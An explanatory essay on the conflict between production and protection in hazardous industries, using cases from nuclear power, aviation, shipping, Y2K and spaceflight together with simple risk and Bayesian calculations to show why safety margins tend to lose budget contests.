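# Production versus protection: why safety margins lose budget contests

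## Production, protection and safety margins

Every organisation that runs a hazardous technology divides limited money, people and time between production and protection against accidents. An airline chooses between flying an aircraft and taking it out of service for inspection. A chemical works chooses whether to staff the night shift with two people, who could run the plant, or four, who could also deal with a leak. Safety scientists have argued since at least 1990 that protection tends to lose out in such choices, because its benefit is uncertain, slow to appear and invisible when it works. The argument grew out of accidents in nuclear power, shipping, rail and spaceflight, but developers of frontier AI face the same choice. If the argument is right, competent managers acting in good faith could gradually reduce protection over years without any of them deciding to run a more dangerous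 plant.

### The basic terms

*Production* is the output an organisation exists to deliver, and the money, people and time spent on delivering it. At a paper mill that dries its paper with steam from a large boiler, production includes the reels of paper, the pulp, the machine crews and the running hours. *Protection* is everything spent on preventing accidents or limiting their harm, such as the boiler's relief valves and the operators' training for a loss of water. Some spending belongs to both. A new control system might hold the steam pressure steadier, which would improve the paper and make the boiler safer, so an accountant could enter it under either heading.

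The *safety margin* is the distance between normal operation and the point at which harm occurs. If the boiler runs at 40 bar and would rupture at 120, the pressure margin is 80 bar. Few margins are that easy to quantify. For example, nobody has a figure for how much more tired a crew can get before somebody misreads a gauge. A *reserve* is staff, time, equipment or money that normal operation does not use and that sustains the safety margin. The mill's second feedwater pump is a reserve because it stands idle unless the first pump fails and the boiler starts to run dry.

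A *budget contest* is any decision in which production and protection compete for the same limited resource, which need not be money. For example, a mill shuts its boiler down once a year for inspection. The inspector asks for six days, but the sales manager has orders to fill and wants to allow four. They are competing for two days of boiler time.

### Reason's argument of 1990

The classic statement of the conflict between production and protection comes from James Reason, an English psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, reviewed disasters including the chemical release at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge. The paper is better known for the "Swiss cheese model", which Flight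 Safety Australia traced to it in an obituary of Reason, who died in February 2025. In that model, an accident happens when holes in successive layers of defence line up. The argument about resources takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper.

Senior executives set a system's production and safety goals, and much of their work is allocating finite resources, which Reason listed as money, equipment, people and time. He wrote that the two goals are "clearly compatible" in the long term, but that in the short term, resources given to production could diminish safety, and vice versa. He expected executives to tend to favour production in these dilemmas, for two reasons.

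One difference is that spending on safety has less predictable results than spending on productivity, at least in the short term, because chance plays a large part in causing accidents. A mill that buys a faster winding machine knows roughly how many more reels it will ship. If it buys a second feedwater pump instead, it may go thirty years without needing it, or may have a fire in the paper store the following month, where the pump would make no difference.

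Production and safety also differ in the quality of their feedback. Reason described feedback from production as "unambiguous, rapid, compelling" and, when it is good, highly reinforcing. Feedback about safety is mostly negative and intermittent, often misleading, and may become compelling only after a major accident or a string of incidents.

He added that executives who pay attention to this feedback can still misread it. They may blame a bad safety record on careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and safe practices already in place. They could therefore misjudge where to spend money.

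Safety margins can lose budget contests even when managers are not greedy and care about safety. Both reasons concern how visible a benefit is, not how large it is.

Reason offered little evidence for the claim about resources. He cited a 1988 workshop paper by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer to support the point about certainty, but he cited nothing for the point about feedback and gave no figures on budgets. The data in Reason's paper concern a different part of the argument, the one about latent failures.

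### Latent failures

Reason used the term *latent failure* for a decision or action whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger such as an operator's slip or a technical fault. He contrasted latent failures with active failures, which are errors and violations at the controls that cause immediate harm. Latent failures mostly come from people far from the controls: designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers, and maintenance staff.

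A bad budget cut can go unnoticed. The Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour in 1987 with its bow doors open. The immediate cause was an oversight on board, but Reason described the crew as overworked and undermanned, and under strong management pressure to keep to the schedule for docking at Dover. A smaller crew and a tighter schedule save money on every crossing, and the added risk is hard to notice because someone still closes the doors on nearly every crossing.

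Reason's figures came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems accounted for 52% and design deficiencies for 33%. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of the human performance problems, or roughly 22% of all root causes. These figures are decent support for the view that trouble usually starts away from the control room. The argument about budgets would also need evidence that a shortage of money or time contributed to the bad procedures, which the figures don't provide.

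Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the human body but conceded that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". He thought it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident had shown them where to look. The same worry applies to spending cuts, because after an explosion almost any earlier cut looks like a cause.

He described a tendency for protection to lose, and he thought the exceptions worth studying. Borrowing from the sociologist Ron Westrum, he distinguished "pathological" organisations, which habitually sacrifice safety to productivity, often under severe economic pressure, from "generative" ones, which set themselves safety targets beyond ordinary expectations and meet them.

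### The 1997 book

The argument reached most of its readers through Reason's book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Sherwood Jones, surveying the field, judged the book, rather than the earlier work, to be the influential publication. He placed it alongside Jens Rasmussen's model of drift toward unsafe operation, which appeared in the same year. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* quotes the book's definition of an organisational accident as a rare and often catastrophic event in a complex technology. Such an accident has many causes, involving people at different levels of a company, and can devastate people who had no part in the work. Reason included banks in the definition, along with nuclear plants and airlines.

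The 1990 paper had set production against *safety*. The book paired production with *protection* and explained why the partnership is seldom equal. *Beyond Ordinary Part 2* (O'Neill, 2013), a safety consultant's paraphrase of the book's argument, restates the two original reasons. It adds that production brings in the income, and that managers generally come from a production background and so know how that side of the business works. Unlike those Reason gave in 1990, this last reason concerns who makes the decision, and better information about safety would not remove it.

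A diagram that O'Neill adapts from Reason's book shows a line of balance between production and protection. An organisation that strays too far to one side of the line ends in catastrophe, and one that strays too far to the other goes bankrupt. The book also introduced a "safety space". *Assessing Institutional Resilience* (Wood, Dannatt and Marshall, 2006) summarises this as a space in which organisations move back and forth between increasing resistance and increasing vulnerability to accidents. Reason looked to culture for a remedy. The book's ninth chapter, *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997), describes an ideal safety culture as an engine that keeps driving a system toward safety whatever the personality of its leaders or its "current commercial concerns", though Reason admitted that this ideal is hard to achieve.

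The collapse of Barings Bank, which Reason (1998) recalled in *Achieving a safe culture*, shows protection competing with other work for managers' limited attention. Shortly before the collapse, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of their Singapore trading office. The group treasurer later admitted that they should have reconciled the accounts before doing anything else, but said that "there was always something else more pressing".

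The idea became official doctrine in aviation. Training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) show protection and production as competing demands on management, with "bankruptcy" as the result of favoring protection too heavily and "catastrophe" as the result of favoring production too heavily. The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) devotes a section to this "management dilemma" and states that airlines and other service providers now readily accept the need for balance.

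However, acceptance of the idea supports it less than evidence would. Wood and colleagues interviewed 32 senior managers from safety and flight operations departments at airlines in the Asia-Pacific region. The tension between production and safety came up when the managers discussed leadership, which they saw as a key contributor to safety. That suggests the dilemma is real to the people who face it, but the interviews did not measure whether production or safety got the money. Sixteen years after Reason's paper, Wood and colleagues also remarked that work on airlines' resilience to accidents had stayed largely conceptual, with little empirical testing, and they proposed "production versus safety" as a variable for others to test.

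### Losing and wrongly losing

Two questions tend to get run together here. Does protection in fact lose budget contests? And when it loses, is that a mistake?

Answering the first question means finding out where the contested resources went, but what counts as a loss needs careful definition. O'Neill points out that if production increases and an organisation does nothing about protection, its safety margins shrink. Suppose the mill adds a second paper machine, runs the boiler harder to feed it and keeps the same number of maintenance hours. The accounts will show no cut to safety, but the margin will be smaller. Conversely, a mill that replaces its boiler with a less dangerous source of heat can spend less on protection and end up safer.

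The second question needs a standard for how much protection is enough, because more is not always better. The ICAO manual warns that excessive resources for safety controls may make an activity unprofitable and so endanger the organisation itself, just as excessive resources for production can lead to an accident. Similarly, Reason (2008), in *In Search of Safety*, rejected zero accidents as a goal for real systems. He proposed instead that an organisation seek the greatest resistance to hazards it can attain with finite resources while staying in business. A reserve can therefore be too large, and cutting one is not in itself an error.

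The simplest standard compares the cost of a reserve with the harm it prevents on average. Let *c* be what the reserve costs each year, *H* the total harm an accident would do, to outsiders as well as to the company, and *d* the amount by which the reserve lowers the yearly chance of that accident. The reserve is worth keeping if

*c* < *d* × *H*.

Suppose the mill's second pump costs $100,000 a year to keep ready and a boiler explosion would do $50 million of harm. If the pump lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by 1 in 250, it prevents an average of $200,000 of harm a year, and scrapping it is a mistake. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an average of $50,000 a year, and by this calculation the mill should scrap it. A company or regulator might reasonably pay more than the average harm to avoid a catastrophe, which would shift the threshold but leave the problem the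 same. The decision depends on *d*, the reduction in the yearly chance of an explosion, which nobody at the mill can observe. An engineer who believes the first figure and a finance director who believes the second could both be arguing honestly.

An accident or near miss does not fully settle an argument over how large a safety margin should be. In 2004 gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, and bubbled up through the sea around it. To stop the flow, the crew had to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, but their ordinary supplies were insufficient. According to SINTEF, they mixed 160 cubic metres of emergency mud from the water, barite and bentonite they had available, and had 8 to 10 cubic metres left when the pressure in the well fell to zero. The barite stock looked barely adequate afterwards, though a manager might have had a respectable case for reducing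 it the day before. The right amount to carry depends on how often blowouts of that size occur and what storage costs, and a single blowout is little evidence of either.

For the same reason, a finding that protection lost nine contests out of ten would not show that any of those decisions was wrong. Reason's argument does give grounds for suspicion. If managers respond to how visible a benefit is, and the benefits of protection are harder to see, they will sometimes cut reserves that were worth their cost. But in his 2008 account, losses, frightening near misses, and pressure from regulators and the public drive organisations back toward safety, more strongly the closer they come to the vulnerable end of the safety space. He thought the improvements were often short-lived, because managers "forget to be afraid" and start moving resources back to production. The model cannot be used to determine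 where an organisation spends most of its time between those two pulls, or whether that is near the level of protection it ought to have.

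## How production gains and safety gains show themselves

According to Reason, protection loses budget contests because production gains are more certain than safety gains, arrive sooner and are easier to see. These differences tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which matters most, but in some cases one is present without the others.

### A cut that looks good for years

Suppose a plant can save $1 million a year by cutting a reserve, such as a standby crew that takes over if the cooling system fails. The cut would raise the yearly chance of a serious accident from 0.5% to 1%. An accident would do $300 million of harm, including harm to outsiders.

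| | Keep the reserve | Cut the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $1 million | $0 |
| Yearly chance of an accident | 0.5% | 1% |
| Average accident loss per year | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Total average cost per year | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| Chance of ten years without an accident | about 95% | about 90% |

The cut saves $1 million a year but adds an average of $1.5 million a year in accident losses, so it is a bad bargain. It would break even only if an accident cost $200 million, since 0.5% of $200 million is $1 million.

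However, people at the plant see only what actually happens, not the average outcome. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of ten years without an accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after the cut, and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, with the reserve in place. Most likely there will be no accident either way, and a manager who makes the cut will have saved $10 million, so the worse decision will look like the better one about nine times in ten.

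### Certainty

The $1 million saving is certain, but in about 199 years out of 200, the reserve makes no difference to whether an accident happens. Managers may therefore seem to cut reserves because they prefer a sure thing.

But people often pay to avoid uncertainty. A homeowner who insures a house against fire accepts a sure loss, the premium, to avoid an unlikely but much larger one. The premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit, so the homeowner loses money on average. The reserve is a much better deal because it costs $1 million a year and prevents an average of $1.5 million of harm. A manager who simply disliked uncertainty would keep it, and might keep it even if an accident cost somewhat less than $200 million.

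The comparison with insurance is imperfect. Laws and mortgage lenders make people buy a lot of insurance they might otherwise skip. A policy also pays a definite sum after a recognisable event, whereas the reserve only halves the chance of an accident, and nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Insurers can usually price a policy from years of claims, while the plant's engineers may be close to guessing. Such guesswork, which left the paper mill's engineer and finance director disagreeing over the second pump, probably hurts protection more than uncertainty itself does.

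Production gains can be very uncertain too. Drug companies pay for trials of compounds that will mostly fail, and software firms develop products that may never sell. Reason's description of production outcomes as "relatively certain" fits a faster machine at a paper mill better than a research department. Companies still fund research year after year, perhaps partly because research projects usually have a recognisable outcome. When a drug trial ends, the company learns whether it has a drug it can sell, whereas a plant's managers may never learn that the standby crew prevented an accident.

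### Timing

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005), the engineer Karen Marais argued that performance and safety appear to conflict because organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety, indirectly, over the long term. A project manager can usually measure the money, time and performance given up for a safety practice. The benefits emerge later, perhaps only as "non-accidents" or retrofits that nobody had to make. The manager can also usually simplify a procedure or skip a safety activity without making an accident imminent. Marais thought a longer time horizon would ease the tension.

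She also considered effects beyond the single project. A space agency that looks at one probe in isolation might accept a risk because it could absorb the loss, but a failed mission can also lead to investigations, modifications to other projects, lawsuits and a loss of political support. NASA suspended shuttle flights after both the Challenger and the Columbia accidents. In the example, a manager who counts only $150 million of damage to the plant itself would cut the reserve, because it would seem to prevent only $750,000 of harm a year. If an accident would also shut the company's other plants and cost another $150 million, the reserve is worth keeping.

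A large organisation also sees consequences sooner. A company with 20 such plants should expect one accident in ten years if it keeps all the reserves and two if it cuts them. The cuts lower its chance of a decade without an accident from about 37% to about 13%.

Marais blamed some of the conflict on late design decisions. Engineers who add protective devices after finishing a design have few options left, so they may have to sacrifice performance or pay for a redesign. If they consider safety from the start, they may find a solution that costs little. This argument is plausible for a new spacecraft, but it is less help to a manager deciding whether to keep paying a standby crew.

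She overstated her case when she wrote that investment in safety "always pays off" in the long term. If an accident would cost only $150 million in total, the reserve loses $250,000 a year on average, however far ahead the manager looks.

A longer horizon doesn't change the merits of the cut in this example, because the risk rises on the day of the cut and the average extra loss is $1.5 million every year from then on. The problem is mostly that the added risk is hard to see, since evidence of it takes decades to build up. Even over fifty years, far longer than most managers stay in a job, the chance of at least one accident is about 39% without the reserve and 22% with it.

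Timing alone can matter when the risk takes years to rise, as it might after a cut to training or corrosion inspections. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 0.5% for five years after the cut, then rises to 1% for good. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the savings are worth $10 million today and the extra accident losses $9.3 million, so the cut looks sensible. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth $20 million and the losses $23.5 million, so it does not. A company could therefore understand the risk fully and still make the cut because it values the near future more. But discounting also reduces the value of slow production gains. Aircraft makers still develop new models, though they may wait more than a decade to recover the development costs.

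### Visibility

In 1987 the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". As Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *HRO and RE*, "dynamic" refers to the work and "non-event" to the outcome. People keep making adjustments so that, in Weick's words, "problems are momentarily under control due to compensating changes in components", and no accident happens. At a paper mill, the boiler operators might correct the water level, investigate an odd reading and postpone a job because a valve is sticking. If they do all this well, the log shows steady steam pressure, much as it would after a shift when nothing needed correcting.

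The mill's production is much easier to see, because anyone can count the reels of paper. Managers can make production goals even more prominent. Marais recounts that NASA, under public criticism over the International Space Station, gave its employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of one of the station's modules. The nearest equivalent for safety is the sign at a factory gate showing the number of days since the last accident, but that number goes up with each accident-free day whether the factory is well protected or just lucky.

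The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objected that nobody can count, or even notice, a non-event. He preferred to call safety a dynamic *event* and to count the things that go right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, the other 9,999 are successes to learn from. Studying ordinary work might well reveal how people keep a plant safe, but a mere count of successes, like the sign at the gate, would barely reflect the reserve's benefit. The plant in the example would average 99.5 accident-free years per century with the reserve and 99 without it.

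Visibility also depends on who is looking. Haavik and colleagues note that the people who do a job know very well what it involves, while their managers may not. *The art of measuring nothing* (Lofquist, 2010) describes such a gap at Avinor, Norway's air traffic control provider, which was closing control centres in a reorganisation meant to make it more commercial. Lofquist followed the company for three years, using staff questionnaires from before and during the changes, 30 interviews and survey data from the national accident investigation board. Staff thought safety had declined significantly, but the accident and incident figures did not change. The board reviewed Norwegian aviation as a whole in 2005 and judged that safety was still high. But it warned that accident statistics could hardly show whether safety had improved or worsened, and that the harmful effects of such changes seldom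 lead to accidents for several years.

The controllers may have noticed a shrinking safety margin that did not show up in the statistics. They also had reasons to resent the reorganisation, and resentment could have made the system seem less safe to them. Lofquist found that people's attitudes to the changes were strongly related to how safe they thought the system was, which fits either explanation.

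Some protection is easy to see. When a boiler's relief valve opens, everyone nearby can hear it, and a computer security team can list the attacks it blocked. Managers probably find this kind of protection easier to defend than the training that stops operators from letting the pressure get that high. They might favour it for that reason, though a valve that keeps opening suggests something else at the plant is wrong.

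Reporting near misses is one way to make safety gains more visible. Nelson Repenning, a management professor who has investigated industrial accidents, recommends it in the MIT Sloan interview *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*. He says that in hazardous industries, incidents tend to fall as reports of near misses rise. But a plant that follows his advice may record ten times as many near misses as before, and the boss may then ask why safety is getting so much worse. His interviewer, Christopher Reichert, had a similar problem when he ran the IT department for a group of Australian radio stations. The systems never went down, so the finance chief asked him whether his team was worth the money.

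### The year-2000 repairs

The same question arose on a much larger scale after organisations around the world repaired their computers for the year 2000. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The shortcut made sense in the 1960s, when storage was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he ran the US central bank, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that it "never entered our minds" that the programs would last more than a few years. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?*, Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and estimated worldwide spending was between $300 billion and $500 billion.

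Very little broke when computer clocks reached 1 January 2000. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had been a sceptic, later recalled that everyone "claimed victory" (Quiggin, in *Y2K*). Sceptics thought the quiet day proved that the danger had been exaggerated, while supporters of the repairs thought it proved that the repairs had worked.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent on Y2K. His best evidence was a comparison with countries and organisations that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to stay away, but Italy had no serious trouble. Small firms and schools that had not prepared also had few problems, if any. Quiggin thought that most organisations should have repaired their critical systems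 in advance and fixed the others only if they failed.

Others explained the quiet differently. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software fixes went out worldwide, so people who prepared also protected people who didn't. Quiggin rejected arguments like these. He argued that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that less advanced countries should have had more trouble if old software was the problem. He also asked why Australia shouldn't have borrowed other countries' fixes if doing so worked so well. That is a good question for any one country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the fixes.

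There was also direct evidence that some systems would have failed. Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international consulting on the problem, collected examples in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1997 Chrysler shut an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999, and the security system then stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, all of which it regarded as critical to safety and quality. It found that 83 used dates and that 4% of those, only about three controllers, would have had problems in 2000.

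Thomas's most useful case is a pair of aluminium smelters that ran the same software. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the software at one smelter could not handle day 366. It shut the smelter down and damaged equipment. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time and overrode the system by hand. The case shows the damage a failure could do, but also that people could wait for a failure elsewhere and then respond successfully. That would have been much harder if systems everywhere had failed at the same midnight. Quiggin thought such a simultaneous failure unlikely, because many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious trouble.

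To find out whether the money was wasted, researchers would have needed to compare similar systems with and without repairs. Ideally, they would have repaired the systems of a randomly chosen half of the organisations in one country and industry, then compared the total cost of repairs, failures and emergency fixes in the two groups. Setting the clocks forward on unrepaired copies would have been cheaper, but would have shown only what broke, not whether it was cheaper to fix it before or after. Quiggin found that nobody had carried out a serious evaluation. Australia's official report on its repairs, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and included no cost-benefit analysis. Quiggin is probably right that many organisations repaired more than they needed to, and Thomas is probably right that some repairs prevented expensive failures, but their evidence doesn't show how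 much of the spending was wasted.

The repairs were funded even though their benefits were about as invisible as they could be, which is awkward for the idea that protection loses because its benefits are invisible. Quiggin attributed this to blame. People who argued for waiting had little to gain if they were right and faced blame or even lawsuits if something failed, while people who argued for repairing everything were safe, since they could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The problem was also simple enough for a juror to understand and had a known date, which helped. A manager who cuts a standby crew has no such date and can put off restoring it for another year without missing a deadline.

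## What an accident-free record can prove

The ten accident-free years since the plant cut its standby crew are weak evidence that it never needed the crew, though its manager can cite them. The cut raised the yearly chance of a $300 million accident from 0.5% to 1%, but nobody at the plant knows those two percentages, and ten years is far too short a time to estimate them from the record.

### The rule of three

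If *p* is the chance of an accident in any one year, the chance of *n* independent years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long quiet run would take remarkable luck, so a quiet run is evidence against high values of *p*. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at luck of 1 in 20. The highest risk still compatible with the record is then the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

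The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster of their own. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 1%.

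Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut only for more than 30 trials. For ten accident-free years, the exact formula is better and gives an upper bound of about 26% on the annual risk. The plant could have a one-in-four chance of an accident every year and still, by luck, get through a decade without one. Bounding the annual risk at 1% takes about 298 accident-free years.

People can also misuse the bound by treating it as an estimate, which overstates the risk. The record can't rule out a yearly risk of 26%, but engineers usually have good reasons to think the real risk is much lower. If the plant's accountant took 26% as an estimate, average accident losses would come to $78 million a year, and almost any reserve would seem worth its cost. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire when people use them in later calculations, and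 concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several of these bounds.

### Updating a belief

The candid approach is to state what people believed before the quiet years and work out how far the quiet years should move them. Bayes' rule does this for two rival explanations, A and B:

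odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true).

Suppose people at the plant think it equally likely that the cut was harmless, leaving the annual risk of an accident at 0.5%, or that it doubled the risk to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident is 95.1% if the cut was harmless and 90.4% if it wasn't. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.05, so ten such years move the odds that the cut was harmless from even to 1.05 to 1, a probability of about 51%. A probability of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which would take about 584 years without an accident.

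A manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that the cut doubled the risk expects it to add $750,000 a year in accident losses, half of the $1.5 million it would add if it did double the risk. That is less than the saving, so the cut seems reasonable to the manager. An engineer who is 80% sure that the cut doubled the risk expects it to add $1.2 million a year, and wants the crew back. After ten years without an accident, their estimates should fall only to about $731,000 and $1.19 million, so they would still disagree even if both interpreted the evidence correctly.

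An accident would be stronger evidence than a year without one. If the cut doubled the risk, an accident is twice as likely in any year, so seeing one would halve the odds that the cut was harmless. It would take about 138 accident-free years to restore those odds. Still, someone who started at even odds and saw an accident in the first year should give a one-in-three chance that the cut was harmless.

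Ten years without an accident are good evidence that a cut was not very reckless. Suppose the cut was either harmless or raised the yearly risk of an accident to 30%. Ten accident-free years would then raise the probability that it was harmless from 50% to 97%. But this cut stops being worthwhile once it raises the yearly risk above about 0.83%, and a decade is far too short to detect a risk that low.

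### Records from a different plant

Those ten years came after the cut. A manager who is still proposing a cut has a record only from years when the standby crew was on duty. The risk in those years was 0.5% whether or not the plant could safely do without the crew, so ten years without an accident were equally likely either way. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore exactly 1, and the record doesn't change the odds, however long it is. A log of the crew's call-outs would be more useful, because each call-out is an occasion when the plant might have had an accident without them.

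Conditions can also change without anybody cutting a reserve. NASA's space shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, in 1986. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares estimates of the shuttle's risk from different years. In 1982 one company used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later an analyst at another company relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. Someone who initially thought 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 35 equally likely should, after 24 safe flights, have favoured 1 in 1,000 by about two to one.

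That reading of the record would have been reasonable but wrong. A much later analysis, which drew on knowledge from both shuttle accidents, put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. If the risk stayed near that level, the 24 safe flights had only about a one-in-eight chance of happening. Challenger should have changed minds quickly, because an accident on any given flight is almost 30 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 35 as at 1 in 1,000. An accident at the plant is much weaker evidence, because the two possible risks there differ only by a factor of two.

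The shuttle's risk then changed several times. The redesign after Challenger lowered it by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, in compliance with a directive from the American workplace safety regulator. More debris began to hit the orbiter, and according to Benjamin and colleagues the chance of losing a crew rose by about 80%. NASA had flown the shuttle more than 80 times by then, but those flights were poor evidence about a tank with the new foam. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the orbiter broke up on its way home.

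### Testing for very low failure rates

An organisation that cannot wait centuries for a record might try to produce one by testing. That works for moderate failure rates, but regulators have asked for fewer than one failure in a billion hours from some critical airliner equipment. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

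*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), works through a similar case. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running, the average wait would be 114 years, and the paper notes that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

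A tester could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

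Systems that rarely act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. But an aircraft's flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice as well as testing. It found that combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them, but that these claims would still fall short of what some real applications required, often by several orders of magnitude.

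In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more operation, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation and the checks on its output were trustworthy. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

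Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Other readers had used their argument to defend certification by good practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates, regulators may as well check that engineers followed the recommended methods. Littlewood and Strigini replied that there was little hard evidence of how well those methods work. They preferred regulators to admit that their confidence was limited, and perhaps to set a less demanding requirement at first and openly treat it as a decision about acceptable risk. A flight computer might well be as reliable as the regulator demands, even though its makers can't prove it.

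### Counting something more frequent

An accident-free record becomes better evidence as exposure grows. It would take 584 accident-free plant-years to nearly settle the argument about the standby crew. Twenty identical plants would accumulate those in about 29 years, and 600 plants in about one year, but it is hard to find enough plants that are really alike.

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents that melted a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Reactor Safety Study, an early American risk analysis, had predicted one such accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents was only about 4%, so the predicted rate was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole. But the study was about American reactors, and only one of the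 three accidents happened in America.

The other way to get a more informative record is to count a more common event that can lead to the accident. American aviation regulators did this when they decided how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner could fly.

### Twin-engine airliners

The restriction dates from 1936, when an airline had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along its route, according to *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. A later version required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured by flying time on one engine. The limit provided a safety margin because, if one engine failed, the other had less time to fail before the plane could land. It also made airlines use more time and fuel when the direct route crossed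 an ocean.

The FAA relaxed the limit in stages, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Its 1985 target was a chance of no more than 1 in 100 million per hour of losing both engines from independent causes. To show this from their record alone, airlines would have needed about 300 million flight hours without a double failure.

Instead, the FAA counted shutdowns of single engines in flight. It normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours from the world's airlines with a given combination of aircraft and engine before it would treat the results as meaningful. That is enough to distinguish between quite different shutdown rates. An engine that shuts down 0.05 times per 1,000 hours would average 12.5 shutdowns, while one that shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours would average five. The worse engine would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer shutdowns.

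We can calculate the chance that both engines shut down from the rate of single shutdowns. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine shuts down once in 20,000 hours, so the chance that one of the two shuts down in a given hour is 1 in 10,000. The pilot then flies for up to two hours on the other engine, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in that time. Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in 100 million per flight hour, which matches the FAA's target.

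The current limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The table's last column shows the same calculation for each limit, using four hours for the longest flights.

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Average shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours | Calculated chance of losing both engines, per billion flight hours |
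|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The maximum allowed engine shutdown rate falls faster than the permitted diversion time rises, so by this measure an aircraft approved for 180 minutes is safer than one that barely qualifies for 120. The FAA had good evidence that the aircraft could do without the margin it cut.

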